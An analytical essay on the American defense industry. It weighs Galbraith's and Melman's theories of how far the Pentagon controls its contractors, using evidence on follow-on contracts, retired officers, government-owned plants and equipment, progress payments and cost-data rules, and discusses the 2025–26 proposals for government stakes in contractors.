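Galbraith later gave a stronger counterexample to his own argument. In a 1986 lecture, *The Military Power and the Larger Complex*, he argued that the military had become an independent force in both superpowers. He said he could not speak with equal authority about the Soviet Union, but he doubted that the socialist state fully controlled its military, because no great bureaucracy passively accepts outside control. Soviet weapons makers had no shareholders. If the arms race had the same momentum there,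 private ownership cannot have been its main cause.

Supporters of nationalization can reply that it would still close off one channel of influence. The Stimson Center's *Is nationalizing the defense industry such a bad idea?* (2025) argues that even a partial public stake would give the government leverage over how much a contractor spends on lobbying Congress and how much on internal investment. According to Olivier, the defense sector spent $151 million on lobbying in 2024. The argument is plausible for lobbying, which a single statute could forbid a public corporation to do, but senators would still have reason to protect a shipyard with ten thousand jobs.

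The economist Milton Friedman objected on grounds of efficiency. "Has a nationalized Post Office worked well?" he asked in Time. He said that losses matter as much as profits in private enterprise because they drive out companies that perform badly. The magazine added that nationalized industries usually become political playthings, and that about 31 million people held stock in the hundred largest contractors and might object to losing their shares.

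Friedman's point applies well to firms that the market can put out of business, but less well to a company with no competitors and a customer that cannot do without it, which is what Galbraith said the contractors were. The private contractors have not been obviously thrifty, either. Olivier points to the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, which cost $25,000 in 1991 and now sells for around $400,000. General inflation accounts for only a small part of that increase, although small orders and new components may account for more.

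None of this shows that a state firm would do better. Olivier credits the Pentagon with splitting the atom and developing the internet, but universities and private companies did much of that work with public money, so these successes support public funding more than public ownership. Acquisition Talk's *Are defense firms really public firms?* predicts the opposite, that nothing would slow the adoption of new technology more than full nationalization, but it doesn't compare public and private producers either.

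### How well has the theory lasted?

Galbraith's general theory of the corporation has not held up well. He expected giant companies to last because they would control their markets. Digitopoly (2017) shows that of the ten most valuable American companies in 1967, only Standard Oil, by then Exxon Mobil, was still in the top ten fifty years later. Foreign competitors and new technologies had overtaken the other nine, and large investment funds had given shareholders back much of the power he thought they had lost for good.

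Earlier tests had also gone badly. If planning works, industries with a strong technostructure should be more stable than others. *Searching for the New Industrial State* took heavy use of capital as a sign of a strong technostructure and found no relation between capital use and stability in thirteen of eighteen comparisons. Galbraith's book still has defenders. The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic* observes that Boeing would never have built its 787 airliner if it had doubted that the plane would sell. That is true, but it is equally true of a small business such as a bakery, so it doesn't specifically support Galbraith's account of large firms.

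Galbraith's prediction that giant firms would last came closest to being right in weapons, the part of the economy he chose as his clearest case. Olivier lists the five dominant contractors of the 2020s as Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman, RTX (formerly Raytheon) and Boeing. All five descend from companies in Weidenbaum's 1962 sample. They lasted partly by absorbing others, in mergers that have cut the number of prime contractors from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. One could explain their survival without the technostructure, because a single buyer kept placing orders and allowed the mergers. The seven marks do not depend on Galbraith's theory, since anyone can check them against contracts and balance sheets.

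### The revival of 2025 and 2026

The idea of nationalizing contractors never quite disappeared. Charlie Cray and Lee Drutman argued in a law journal in 2005 for putting the defense industry into direct public service, and History News Network's *Why It's Time to Nationalize the US Defense Industry* endorsed their case. These proposals came from outside government, mostly from the left.

In August 2025 President Trump, a Republican, announced that the government would take a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. A few days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the government could take stakes in major defense contractors too. He said that Lockheed Martin got 97 percent of its revenue from the federal government and called the way the country had financed its munitions a "giveaway."

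The 97 percent figure is too high if it means direct sales to the US government. Those made up 73 percent of Lockheed's sales in 2024, according to its annual report, including about 65 percent to the Defense Department. Most of the rest came from foreign customers, some of whom bought through the US government. On a strict reading of Galbraith's rule, Lockheed would now fall short of the 75 percent threshold.

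Lutnick's argument also differed from Galbraith's, since it was an investor's complaint that the public paid for these companies and got no share of the gains. The Stimson Center welcomed the remarks but stressed political influence, calling the largest contractors "effectively extensions of the state." In Compact, Olivier proposed that the government buy 51 percent of each of the five largest contractors and let Congress appoint public representatives to their boards. Olivier wanted to take the profit motive out of war, an aim closer to Galbraith's.

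The share of an overpayment that the government recovers depends on the size of its stake. Suppose the Pentagon overpays a contractor by $100 million. If the government owns 10 percent of the company, its shares gain about $10 million, ignoring taxes, and the other $90 million goes to private shareholders. If it owns 51 percent, $49 million still goes to them. The whole overpayment stays in public hands only under full ownership, as in Galbraith's bond exchange. With 51 percent government ownership, the company would still have private investors who gained from higher prices and larger orders, and directors with legal duties to them. The government would gain too, which might make it a less critical customer.

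In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a much narrower investment. To get more rocket motors built, it would put $1 billion into the missile-propulsion business of L3Harris, a contractor smaller than the big five, through a security that could convert into shares. The government would share in the business's gains, as Lutnick had wanted, but L3Harris would keep control of it.

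## Did the Pentagon act as the head office of a single enterprise?

Weidenbaum and Galbraith treated the defense firms as separate companies that depended on the same customer. In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, argued that the firms had become parts of one enterprise, the largest industrial concern in the United States and perhaps in the world. In his view, the Defense Department was its head office, and Lockheed and General Dynamics were in effect its divisions, much as Chevrolet was a division of General Motors.

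### McNamara's central office

After the Second World War, the biggest American manufacturers made too many products in too many places for one office to settle every detail. In a later book chapter, *The American Corporate-State Regime*, Melman wrote that a central office instead set general policy, approved the top appointments in each division and received regular reports, while the divisions' managers ran the factories. Melman believed that Robert McNamara, who left the presidency of Ford to become Defense Secretary in 1961, brought this arrangement to the Pentagon.

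McNamara did centralize the Pentagon. Until then, each service had largely drawn up its own budget. His staff grouped spending by mission, so the Air Force's bombers and the Navy's missile submarines appeared in the same program because both could destroy Soviet cities. A new Defense Supply Agency bought common supplies for all the services and supervised many of their contracts, with offices inside some contractors' plants.

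Melman took President Eisenhower's phrase "military-industrial complex" to mean a loose collaboration of officers, executives and legislators who dealt with one another mainly through the market. He thought McNamara had replaced that market with a formal organization, which Melman called the "state-management." About 15,000 of its staff negotiated contracts, which Melman described as assigning work to subordinate managers. Another 40,000 checked that the firms followed the rules.

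### What a head office does

Melman defined a management by its functions: accumulating capital to invest, and deciding what to produce, how to produce it, how much to make, and where and at what price to sell it. This definition doesn't require ownership, so the Pentagon could meet it while owning only a minority of the capital used in military production, just as General Electric's executives managed factories they did not own.

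Melman (1974), in *How the Military Economy Works*, compared the military budget with the capital American corporations had available from retained profits and depreciation. For every dollar of this corporate capital, the military budget was 35 cents in 1939 and $1.06 in 1971. The comparison is misleading because much of a military budget goes on soldiers' pay, fuel and other running costs. It shows how big the Pentagon had become, but not how much of the contractors' investment the Pentagon controlled.

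Melman had a better case on the choice of products. The Pentagon usually decided which weapons to develop, though Northrop's self-financed F-5 was an exception. It could often choose among several firms, so a contractor mainly sold its ability to meet the Pentagon's specifications. Acquisition Talk's *50 years of state-planned technology* (2019) reprints Senate testimony from June 1975 in which David Soergel warned that centralized technical decisions held the "seeds of formal nationalization."

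Melman cited the Pentagon's procurement regulations as evidence that it controlled how contractors did their work. Contractors needed authorization to subcontract, and government contracting officers could review their designs and order changes. But a contractor was entitled to a price adjustment when the government ordered a change, whereas a head office owes its division nothing for such an order. Changes could also benefit the contractor. The defense analyst Jacques Gansler testified in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977) that constant changes were one way firms got back the money they had lost by bidding too low.

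The Pentagon also decided how many weapons it would buy, and firms needed the government's permission to sell them abroad. The Pentagon and the firm negotiated the price, including the profit. Melman saw this profit as payment to the firm's managers for complying with decisions made above them, because the Pentagon's procurement handbook discussed profit as a way to control contractors' performance.

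Melman explained cost overruns in the same way. The F-111, a fighter-bomber meant for both the Air Force and the Navy, was first estimated to cost $3.9 million per plane, but by December 1969 it cost $12.7 million. Melman considered the extra money equivalent to a grant of capital from a head office to a division. He thought the officials who paid it cared more about enlarging their industrial empire than about keeping costs down. But by his own figures, major weapons already averaged 3.2 times their first estimates before McNamara arrived, close to the F-111's 3.3 times. If overruns were about as large before the head office existed, it probably didn't cause them.

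### Two other explanations

The same facts could mean that the contractors had captured their buyer. Issues in Science and Technology's *Eliminating Excess Defense Production* argues that the Cold War shifted power in the defense establishment overwhelmingly to the companies, which lobby to keep unneeded production lines open. Or, as Galbraith thought, neither side was clearly in charge because both wanted the same weapons. These explanations lead to different expectations:

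| | Who starts a program? | Who survives a cancellation? | Who gains from an overrun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office (Melman) | Pentagon managers | Firms whose capacity the Pentagon wants to keep | Pentagon managers, who control a larger enterprise |
| Capture | The firm, which then persuades the Pentagon | Firms with political influence, even if the Pentagon no longer needs them | The firm's managers and shareholders |
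| Shared interest (Galbraith) | Officers and company engineers together | The firm and the service it supplies, through a similar new program | Both, because the program keeps going |

The evidence on overruns fits Galbraith's account best. Thomas Jones, Northrop's chairman, told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that the Pentagon often budgeted from industry's estimates without holding the companies to them. A low estimate helped a company win the work and helped a service get the program approved. When the cost rose, the Pentagon usually got fewer weapons than planned and often took money from other programs to cover the difference. That was a poor result for a head office running the whole enterprise, but the people attached to the program kept it. Firms did not always gain when the price was fixed, as Lockheed found with its C-5A transport plane.

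### The follow-on pattern

The political scientist James Kurth followed nine major aerospace production lines from 1960 to 1977, counting separate divisions of Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas as separate lines. When one line was finishing a big contract, it usually began production on another within a year, and the new product was usually an improved version of the old one. Kurth called this pattern of contract awards the "follow-on imperative."

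Lockheed's missile division in California, for example, switched production from the Polaris submarine missile to its successor, Poseidon, in 1968, and then to Trident in 1977. Lockheed's Georgia plant went from the C-141 transport to the C-5A in 1968. New aircraft took about three years to develop, so the Pentagon had to award the next contract well before the current one ran out, as it did with the C-5A in 1965.

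Kurth counted 15 of 17 major contracts that the pattern could explain. One exception was the Apollo spacecraft, which went to North American, already NASA's largest contractor, although the company had not built anything similar. The other exception was the C-15, a transport designed for short runways. Douglas received the contract to develop it as work on the Spartan anti-missile missile ended, which fitted the pattern's timing, but the C-15 was not a similar product.

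Four of the 15 cases also fit the pattern only loosely. Kurth counted the F-14 fighter as a follow-on to Grumman's subcontract for the rear of the F-111, and the F-111 itself as a follow-on to a bomber, the B-58. The B-1 bomber came six years after the end of the B-70 it supposedly followed. Another case was a set of modifications to existing transports. Without these four, 11 cases remain, still a striking number.

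Kurth's sample probably exaggerates how well the firms were protected, because he chose production lines that were large in the late 1960s and 1970s, which excluded any that had closed earlier. Republic Aviation, for example, sold almost everything it made to the government in 1962. It finished producing its F-105 fighter-bomber in the mid-1960s without a successor, and Fairchild bought the company in 1965.

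Melman cited Kurth's research as evidence of a central "production control system," arguing that neither chance nor free competition could have sustained such a pattern. But we would expect the same pattern under the other two explanations. A company about to run out of work has a strong reason to lobby, and an air force with bomber crews and bases will probably want another bomber. Kurth himself noted that a follow-on contract renewed both the company that built the weapon and the military organization that used it.

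Gansler thought the pattern might arise without anyone protecting the firms. A company without work puts its best people on the next proposal and offers a very attractive price, while a company that has just won a big contract can't do either. The "lean and hungry" company would therefore tend to win even if the officials choosing between the bids ignored its need for work.

Kurth replied that higher officials had overruled the government's selection board in three cases. The board had preferred Boeing to General Dynamics for the F-111, Boeing to Lockheed for the C-5A, and Martin to North American for Apollo. This is good evidence that something besides the board's technical judgment mattered. It is weaker evidence for the follow-on pattern, because Apollo was one of Kurth's exceptions and the F-111 fit the pattern only loosely. Only the C-5A is a clear case of officials overruling the board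 to give a firm a successor to what it was already making.

The F-111 supports Melman's argument better than it supports the follow-on pattern. General Dynamics had lost about $400 million on its Convair airliners and badly needed the contract. Melman argued that the Pentagon chose the company to keep it available for future work, as a head office might save a struggling division. McNamara said he chose its design because the Air Force and Navy versions had more parts in common. The company's Texas factory also gave politicians a reason to favor it. We can't tell from the award alone which motive was decisive, but the Pentagon's top civilians made the decision against the advice of the military officers who had evaluated the bids.

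In 1977, however, the Pentagon passed over Boeing's Vertol division for a helicopter contract, even though the division might have closed without the work. It added the order, for about 300 helicopters, to a rival's existing line of more than 1,000, because this should have been cheaper than opening a new line. Gansler said that the department had the "guts" to choose on the merits. A head office trying to cut spare capacity might well make this choice, but a captured buyer probably wouldn't.

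In a later essay, *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) found that the follow-on pattern could not easily account for the decision to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. Strategy and rivalry within the bureaucracy explained that decision better. Kurth concluded that no single theory explained all weapons buying.

### Officers in the firms

The last of Galbraith's seven marks was the presence of former officers on a company's staff. In 1969 Senator William Proxmire published a count of these officers, which Acquisition Talk's *2,072 retired top brass officers employed at defense firms, circa 1969* (2019) reprints. The hundred largest contractors employed 2,072 retired officers with the rank of colonel, Navy captain or higher. Lockheed had 210 and Boeing 169, and the five aerospace companies with the most had over a third of the total. Time reported that Senator Paul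 Douglas had counted 721 at 88 of the top hundred firms a decade earlier. Part of the increase may have come from Second World War officers reaching retirement age.

Proxmire worried less about the retired officers than about those still in uniform. An officer a year or two from retirement could see that more than 2,000 colleagues had gone to work for contractors, and might not bargain hard with a future employer. If this happened often, it would support the capture explanation.

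Melman argued that people moving from the companies into the Pentagon did not show that the companies were in charge, since head offices often recruit from their divisions. But Proxmire's officers moved in the opposite direction. A head office can pick a division's managers and recall them, but the Pentagon had not sent these officers. The companies chose whom to hire and paid their salaries.

We can't tell from the numbers whether the officers got their employers better terms. Boeing, second on Proxmire's list, had lost both the F-111 and the C-5A, although the count was made several years after those awards. A proper test would compare contracts negotiated by officers who later joined the company with those negotiated by officers who did not, but the records needed for this were poor. GAO, Congress's audit office, estimated that only about 30 percent of the 6,844 people who should have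 disclosed such jobs in fiscal 1983 had done so.

Officers have continued to move into industry. Hartung (2023) found that 26 of the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023 went to work for the arms industry. The largest group, 15 officers, became directors or advisers of small and medium-sized contractors. These firms presumably value the officers' contacts and knowledge of the military, but they could hardly dominate the Pentagon.

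### Who could overrule the Pentagon?

Even McNamara could not make the services act as one organization. He wanted the Air Force and the Navy to share the F-111, but the Navy thought its version was too heavy. In 1968 Congress refused to fund production of the Navy version, and the Navy got its own fighter, the F-14. The Defense Secretary's historical office titled its chapter on McNamara and the services "Bidding for Control." A RAND report compared the struggle over defense resources to guerrilla warfare, with factions in both Congress and the executive branch.

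Congress could change the Pentagon's plans. Gansler testified that Congress had kept some production lines open for years, at high cost, with money the Pentagon had not requested. Congress was also the main obstacle to selling the government's remaining weapons factories. The Pentagon's wish to sell them counts against Melman's theory, in which the state-management always seeks more control over industry. A Senate subcommittee also investigated the F-111 award for seven years, and its hearings filled thirteen volumes, according to The New York Review of Books.

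Congressional pressure may help explain why the Pentagon resembled General Motors so closely. ProMarket reports that Congress's limits on military budgets led officers to seek better control of their resources. The New Books Network's summary of A. J. Murphy's 2026 book, also titled *Pentagon Capitalism*, describes reformers who made military units buy supplies from one another and state their needs in dollars. The military could adopt corporate methods for its own operations without turning its suppliers into divisions of a single enterprise.

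The firms also kept powers that a corporation's divisions don't have. By Melman's own description, a corporate head office approves the top appointments in its divisions, but the contractors' boards chose their own chief executives. The firms decided which contracts to bid for and how to use their money. General Dynamics' airliners and Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, which both lost heavily, were commercial ventures. The government had not ordered these projects, though it had strong reasons to help when they went wrong.

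Northrop used the same freedom more successfully. Jones told the committee that Northrop had spent over $60 million on plant and equipment to build fuselages for Boeing's 747, under an order worth more than $600 million. Northrop also invested in production of the F-5A fighter and cut the plane's price by 15 percent over six years while prices in general rose by 25 percent, which made it about a third cheaper in real terms. Jones argued that companies invested better than the Pentagon because they could spread the cost of a machine over all their work, while the Pentagon usually considered one weapon at a time.

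## Who supplied the plants, the machines and the working capital?

Northrop bought its own plant and equipment for its 747 work, but contractors did much of their military work in government-owned factories, on machines the government had lent them, with cash it had paid them before delivery. Government plant and progress payments are the second and third of Galbraith's seven marks, and Weidenbaum had cited government plant to explain why the aerospace firms owned so little of their own.

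### Government plants

A GOCO plant is one that the government owns and a contractor operates. For example, the Air Force owned the Texas factory where General Dynamics built the F-16 fighter. The same factory had earlier helped the company win the F-111 contract.

In March 1977 the Pentagon had 131 industrial facilities, according to GAO's *Maintaining Excess Capacity in DOD Industrial Reserve Facilities Costs the Government Millions* (1978). Contractors ran 80 of them and the government ran the other 51. The Pentagon held them under a 1948 act that let it keep a core of factories and a reserve of machine tools for a national emergency.

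Ammunition plants show most clearly why both sides liked the arrangement. A shell factory that runs at full output only in wartime is a poor investment for a private company, but an army can't wait until a war starts to have one built. The government owned the plant and covered the cost of the idle years, while the contractor was paid to run it without having to buy it. GAO's *Government Equipment* (1986), which criticized most of the equipment the Pentagon supplied, accepted that the Army should equip its 25 ammunition plants.

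A contractor generally paid no rent when it used a government-owned plant for military orders. It could rent spare capacity for commercial work if the military service thought this would benefit the government. GAO found signs that these rents were low at the six plants its auditors visited. At five Air Force plants, the contractors commonly put the rent they owed for commercial production toward major repairs and new equipment at the same plants.

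### Government machines in private plants

The government also lent machines to companies that owned their buildings, so a government lathe might stand next to a company lathe. The Pentagon calls these machines government-furnished equipment, and the government keeps title to them.

Greenberg (1969) examined the Air Force's equipment records for April 1966 in *Government-Owned Plant Equipment Furnished to Contractors*, a study for RAND, the Air Force's research contractor. The records listed about 75,000 items that had cost just over $1 billion. Contractors paid rent on 131 of the items and borrowed the rest for free.

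More than 70 percent of the items acquired since 1957 were general-purpose equipment, although one would expect most of them to be useful only for a particular missile. The classification was loose, since nobody checked it closely until a machine fell idle, and the records left out the most specialized tooling. A company could have used many of these machines for other customers, so why didn't it buy them?

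Greenberg's answer was that borrowing was usually more profitable. The Pentagon negotiated a contractor's profit as a percentage of estimated costs, and could take up to two percentage points off if the contractor relied heavily on government property. A contractor that bought its own machine could charge depreciation to the contract, but not the interest on the money it had borrowed. It also risked owning a machine it no longer needed. In Greenberg's terms, slightly rearranged, the contractor's profit is

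with a government machine: (X − β)C

with its own machine: X(C + D) − R − (I − V − D)

Here C is the estimated cost of the contract without the machine, X is the profit rate, and β is the penalty for using government property. I is the cost of the machine, D is the part of that cost the contract covers as depreciation, R is the interest, and V is the machine's value when the contract ends.

Suppose a contract has estimated costs of $10 million and a profit rate of 10 percent, reduced by one percentage point if the contractor borrows a machine. The machine costs $1 million, the contract pays $300,000 in depreciation, and interest comes to $150,000. A contractor that borrows the machine earns $900,000 whoever wins the next contract. If it buys the machine and wins the next contract, the machine is still worth the remaining $700,000, and the profit is $880,000, almost the same. If a rival wins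 and the machine sells for only $400,000, the profit drops to $580,000.

So with a one-point penalty, borrowing is slightly more profitable even if the contractor is certain of the next contract. With the full two-point penalty, a borrowed machine would leave a profit of only $800,000, and a contractor fairly confident of the next contract would do better to buy. In practice, Greenberg found a deduction in the relevant category in only 69 of 815 Air Force contracts and contract changes from late 1966, and it was usually one point. Rewards in the same category may have hidden some of the penalties.

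The Air Force had its own reasons to lend. It knew that some company would win the next bomber contract but not which one, so a large forging press was a safer investment for the Air Force than for any one contractor. Negotiated contracts also gave companies little reason to modernize. A company that cut its costs with a better machine usually lost the saving in the next price negotiation, because the Pentagon based the new price on the lower costs. The Air Force therefore bought the machines itself. One general told Congress that it did so where the savings would repay the cost within two years.

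From 1957, a contractor needed advance approval if more than 25 percent of a government-owned machine tool's use was commercial, and it had to pay rent for the commercial use. But Staats (1967), the head of GAO, testified in *Economy in Government* that in 1965 and 1966 contractors generally had not asked for approval and contracting officers had not required them to. The regulation also did not make clear whether the 25 percent applied to each machine or to the whole plant. GAO found that one contractor had used a $1.4 million government forge press for its own commercial production 78 percent of the time over three years.

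In 1969 the Pentagon raised the rent it charged contractors for machines. A new machine that had cost $100,000 now rented for $3,000 a month, and one over ten years old for $750. Most contractors paid no rent, so the increase did not affect them.

The government also had trouble getting its machines back. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, told Congress that a contractor with government tools "almost certainly can keep them in his plant forever." The contractor only needed permission to use them on his next contract. Greenberg also cites an installation that had 47 turret lathes but only 17 people to operate them. A company that already had government machines could bid for new work without paying to move or install any, which gave it an advantage over its rivals. The Pentagon tried to offset this advantage but never fully removed it.

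### The attempt to withdraw

Official policy was that contractors should supply their own facilities. Robert Charles, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, said that industry could not enjoy the benefits of free enterprise without carrying its burdens.

Companies began to supply more of the plants and equipment themselves. Greenberg quotes a Stanford Research Institute survey of twelve companies, in which government property was worth 69 percent more than company property in 1952–56 but only 5 percent more in 1956–61. The Air Force bought $1.2 billion of new equipment during the Korean War, but only $114 million in 1967, when the Vietnam War was at a similar stage. The aerospace industry planned to spend $830 million of its own money that year, much of it for airliners.

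The totals for the whole Pentagon are harder to follow, because officials counted different things at different times.

| Date | What the figure covers | Original cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Government plants and tools at twelve companies | $895 million (the companies' own: $349 million) |
| June 1966 | Government facilities held by all contractors | $6.2 billion |
| November 1967 | All government property held by contractors, including special tooling | $14.9 billion |
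| 1971 | Plant and test equipment held by contractors | $6.3 billion |
| September 1984 | Plant and test equipment held by contractors | $8.4 billion |

In March 1970 the Pentagon told the services to plan a five-year phase-out of government facilities held by contractors. It exempted nonprofit contractors and government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plants that did not compete with commercial ones. Less than a year later, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard let the services postpone the phase-out wherever it would hurt mobilization plans, the government's interests or the contractor's finances, which covered a great many cases.

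GAO's *Challenges to Reducing Government Equipment in Contractors' Plants* (1977) found that contractors at government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plants had 12 percent less government equipment in June 1976 than the $4.5 billion they had held five years earlier. GAO blamed the lack of a larger reduction on the companies' weak incentives to invest and on doubts about whether the Pentagon could legally sell a machine directly to the company using it.

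Inflation explains part of the rise to $8.4 billion by 1984, so the failure was less complete than it looks. Consumer prices in 1984 were about two and a half times their 1971 level, and the records list each item at its original cost, so the physical stock may well have shrunk. The value of industrial machinery stayed roughly level, while that of vehicles, office furniture and similar equipment more than doubled. GAO estimated that, excluding test equipment, only about $0.4 billion of the property was in the 300 or so production plants that contractors owned. Service, research and nonprofit contractors, some of which worked on military bases, held about $3.3 billion.

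The companies could have paid for some of this equipment themselves. The Air Force let one service contractor buy 99 vehicles with $1.2 million of public money, although the company had been prepared to spend up to $2 million of its own. The government also bought a $1,600 potato peeler for the cafeteria at the F-16 factory. GAO found that officials tended to base these decisions on past practice or the contractor's preference.

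In November 1985 the Navy began requiring contractors to pay for their own production tooling and test equipment. It claimed this had avoided more than $1 billion in costs on two programs, but GAO had not checked the figure. Navy officials argued that companies bought less equipment when they had to spend their own money.

### Progress payments

Besides machines, a contractor needs working capital to pay wages and suppliers for years before it delivers anything. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays these costs as the work goes on. Under a fixed-price contract, the government would ordinarily pay on delivery, so the Pentagon makes progress payments to cover a set share of the costs until then.

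Suppose a company spends $100 million evenly over two years to build a radar system and receives $110 million on delivery at the end. Without progress payments, the money it has tied up rises steadily from zero to $100 million and averages $50 million. Its $10 million profit is $5 million a year, or 10 percent of that average.

If the government instead pays 80 percent of the costs as they arise, the company has at most $20 million of its own money tied up, and $10 million on average. On delivery it receives the remaining $30 million, which returns its $20 million and leaves the same $10 million profit. The profit is still $5 million a year, but that is now an annual return of 50 percent on the money tied up.

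The example leaves out several things:

- The government would expect a lower price in return for the financing. GAO's *Contract Financing* (2024) puts the usual reduction in the profit rate at one to two percentage points. The profit would then be $8 million to $9 million, and the return 40 to 45 percent.
- It assumes that the company pays its bills at once and the government pays the company at once. In twelve real contracts with an 80 percent rate, described by Scantlebury (1978), in *Use of Letters of Credit for Payments to Defense Contractors*, the government supplied 68 to 77 percent of the capital and the contractors 13 to 22 percent. The rest came mostly from wages and suppliers' bills that the contractors had not yet paid.
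- It ignores taxes, the company's buildings and machines, and the risk of an overrun. If the radar cost $110 million to build, the whole profit would disappear, with or without progress payments.

The return in the example is therefore not what shareholders earned on the whole company. Government capital still complicates any comparison of contractors' profits with those of other firms. GAO's *Contract Financing* (2019) gives a more careful calculation for a hypothetical 40-month contract, using the internal rate of return, which accounts for when each payment arrives. Without government financing, the profit rate suggested by the Pentagon's guidelines was 13.8 percent, and the contractor's return was 7.5 percent a year. With 80 percent progress payments, the suggested profit rate fell to 10.4 percent, but the return rose to 30.9 percent a year.

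The government charges no interest on this money, but under the standard terms it takes title to the materials and unfinished work, which protects the government if the company fails. The company can't freely use them for another customer. The cash repays money the company has already spent, though, so it can put its own funds into an airliner, a dividend or anything else.

### Packard's objection

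In March 1971, Packard, who had co-founded the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon had about $10 billion tied up in progress payments, up from about $4 billion in 1964. He called it an inequity to use so much public money to finance a small number of companies (testimony quoted in Acquisition Talk's *David Packard argues against progress payments*). If private lenders had financed the companies instead, the government could have spent the money on something else.

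The usual defense was that the government could borrow more cheaply than its contractors. Packard called this "a perfectly good argument" but said it overlooked administrative and other costs.

In the radar example, if the company borrowed all the money at 8 percent, it would pay $8 million in interest over two years. If the government supplied 80 percent of the money and borrowed at 5 percent, it would pay $4 million in interest and the company would pay $1.6 million. That saves $2.4 million, less the cost of checking the company's claims. Even this overstates the gain, because private lenders charge more partly to cover the risk of default, and taxpayers would now carry much of that risk.

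The contract price determines who gets the saving. In the example, the government spends $4 million on interest, so reducing profit by only $1 million or $2 million would leave the government worse off. It would roughly break even if the cut were as large as the 3.4 points in GAO's hypothetical contract. Packard's suggestion that the full $10 billion was lost to other uses is less convincing. A progress payment is an early payment of money the government would owe on delivery anyway, so the lasting cost is the interest, about $500 million a year at 5 percent.

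### The present rates

The Pentagon has kept the system and made it easier to use. Since 2016 its officials have been able to offer the financing on most longer fixed-price contracts without showing that the contractor needs it. The rate for large companies was 80 percent from 2001 until March 2020, when the Pentagon raised it to 90 percent to help the industry through the pandemic.

GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2022) estimates that this increase, together with some payments made before work began, gave contractors more than $6 billion in extra financing by June 2021. The Pentagon wanted the money to reach smaller suppliers, but it had no contracts with them and could see little of what the prime contractors did with the cash. It later concluded that the higher rate had done little for suppliers. For large companies, it returned to 80 percent on new contracts from July 2023 but kept the higher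 rate on existing ones, according to Inside Defense's *DOD issues post-pandemic progress payment changes*.

In fiscal 2023 the Pentagon made about $28 billion in progress payments and paid another $22 billion when contractors reached agreed milestones, such as the delivery of a major part. These milestone payments can reach 90 percent of the contract price, and the Pentagon found that they sometimes exceed what the contractor has spent, leaving it with none of its own money in the work. In a 2023 study, which GAO reviewed the next year, the Pentagon concluded that its policies generously supported prime contractors' cash flow, while subcontractors generally did less well.

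The *Class Deviation* from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, took effect in February 2026 and sets the rate at 80 percent for large companies and 90 percent for small ones. In 2024, GAO had reported a rate of 95 percent for small companies.

### Does the capital bring control?

Private customers supply capital too. Airlines pay Boeing part of a plane's price long before delivery, and car companies often own the molds and dies in their suppliers' plants. An airline's deposit doesn't give it control of Boeing, so Galbraith's third mark is weak evidence on its own.

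The government has more control when it owns a whole factory, because it can replace the company that runs it. In 2020 the Army replaced Northrop Grumman with Olin as the operator of its Lake City ammunition plant in Missouri, and the machines stayed where they were. Replacing Lockheed Martin, which now runs the Texas fighter plant, would be much harder, because the Air Force owns the building but depends on the company's engineers and its knowledge of the aircraft. Public ownership of a plant therefore gives the most control when the contractor contributes little besides management.

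The government could in principle direct a company by threatening to reduce its progress payments. The Pentagon tried something like this in August 2018, when it proposed cutting the basic rate for large companies to 50 percent. Companies could have earned up to 95 percent by delivering on time, fixing defects and meeting other goals across the whole company. Industry groups objected that financing was meant to cover expenses, not to enforce good behavior. The Pentagon withdrew the plan in October.

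Supplying more capital can weaken the government's position. Scantlebury warned that if contractors had too little of their own money in a contract, the government would lose some of its leverage to make them perform. A company that has already been reimbursed for most of its costs has less to lose by delivering late, and the government may find it hard to recover the money.

In 1962, McDonnell made 97 percent of its sales to the government. If it had relied on bank loans instead of progress payments, its profits would have been lower, but its main customer would have been the same. The Pentagon's power over such companies came mainly from its orders. Providing capital gave it a further reason to examine a company's accounting, since a contractor that wants progress payments must have an accounting system that satisfies the government.

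## How far did the government reach into the firms' books and decisions?

A company needed an acceptable accounting system to get progress payments, but government officials had usually examined its costs before it signed the contract. If the Air Force wanted 500 guidance units for a missile and only one company could make them, it had no rival bids to compare and had to judge the price from the company's own cost estimate.

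### Certified cost data

The company knows much more about those costs than the Air Force does. In 1951 Congress gave GAO access to contractors' records on negotiated contracts, and from 1957 GAO published a series of reports on contracts priced using inflated estimates. In *Role of the General Accounting Office in the Enactment and Implementation* (1968), GAO's general counsel, Keller, said the audits did not show that most contractors had willfully misled the government or that its negotiators had been careless. The negotiators often lacked information that the company had.

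Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, a company negotiating a contract worth more than $100,000 had to give the government its cost and pricing data and certify that they were accurate, complete and current. Contracts were exempt if there was real price competition or if the product had an established catalog or market price. If wrong data had raised the price, the government could recover the difference.

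A company might estimate the price of 500 guidance units using a supplier's quotation of $10,000 for the gyroscope in each one, although its purchasing department already has a newer quotation of $8,000. The estimate is then $1 million too high, and with a 10 percent profit on top, the government can cut the price by $1.1 million. But if the supplier lowers its price only a month after the company and the government agree, a company with a fixed-price contract keeps the $1 million.

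So the act dealt with what a company knew when it negotiated, not how much it later earned. A Pentagon memorandum of September 1967 made explicit that auditors could use a contractor's actual costs to check for defective data, but not to reduce its profit. The government recovered excessive profits through a separate process, renegotiation.

Contractors complained that the act punished honest mistakes, since it applied even if nobody had noticed the newer quotation. Congressman Hébert, who had sponsored the act, introduced a bill in 1963 to exempt such mistakes, but the House committee never held hearings on it. Keller answered that fraud laws already covered dishonest errors, and that a seller who misinforms a buyer should not keep the gain, even if the error was innocent.

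### Auditors and representatives in the plant

The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which the Pentagon created in 1965 from the services' separate audit offices, checked contractors' figures. Its auditors had permanent offices in the largest contractors' plants. They reviewed the estimate before the negotiation and the bills during the work. From late 1967, they also compared the original cost data with what the work had cost. But they could only advise. A contracting officer negotiated the price and could agree to more than the auditors recommended.

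The auditors also looked for costs on the government's "unallowable" list, which included entertainment, donations, interest and most advertising. A company could still spend money on these, but only out of its profit.

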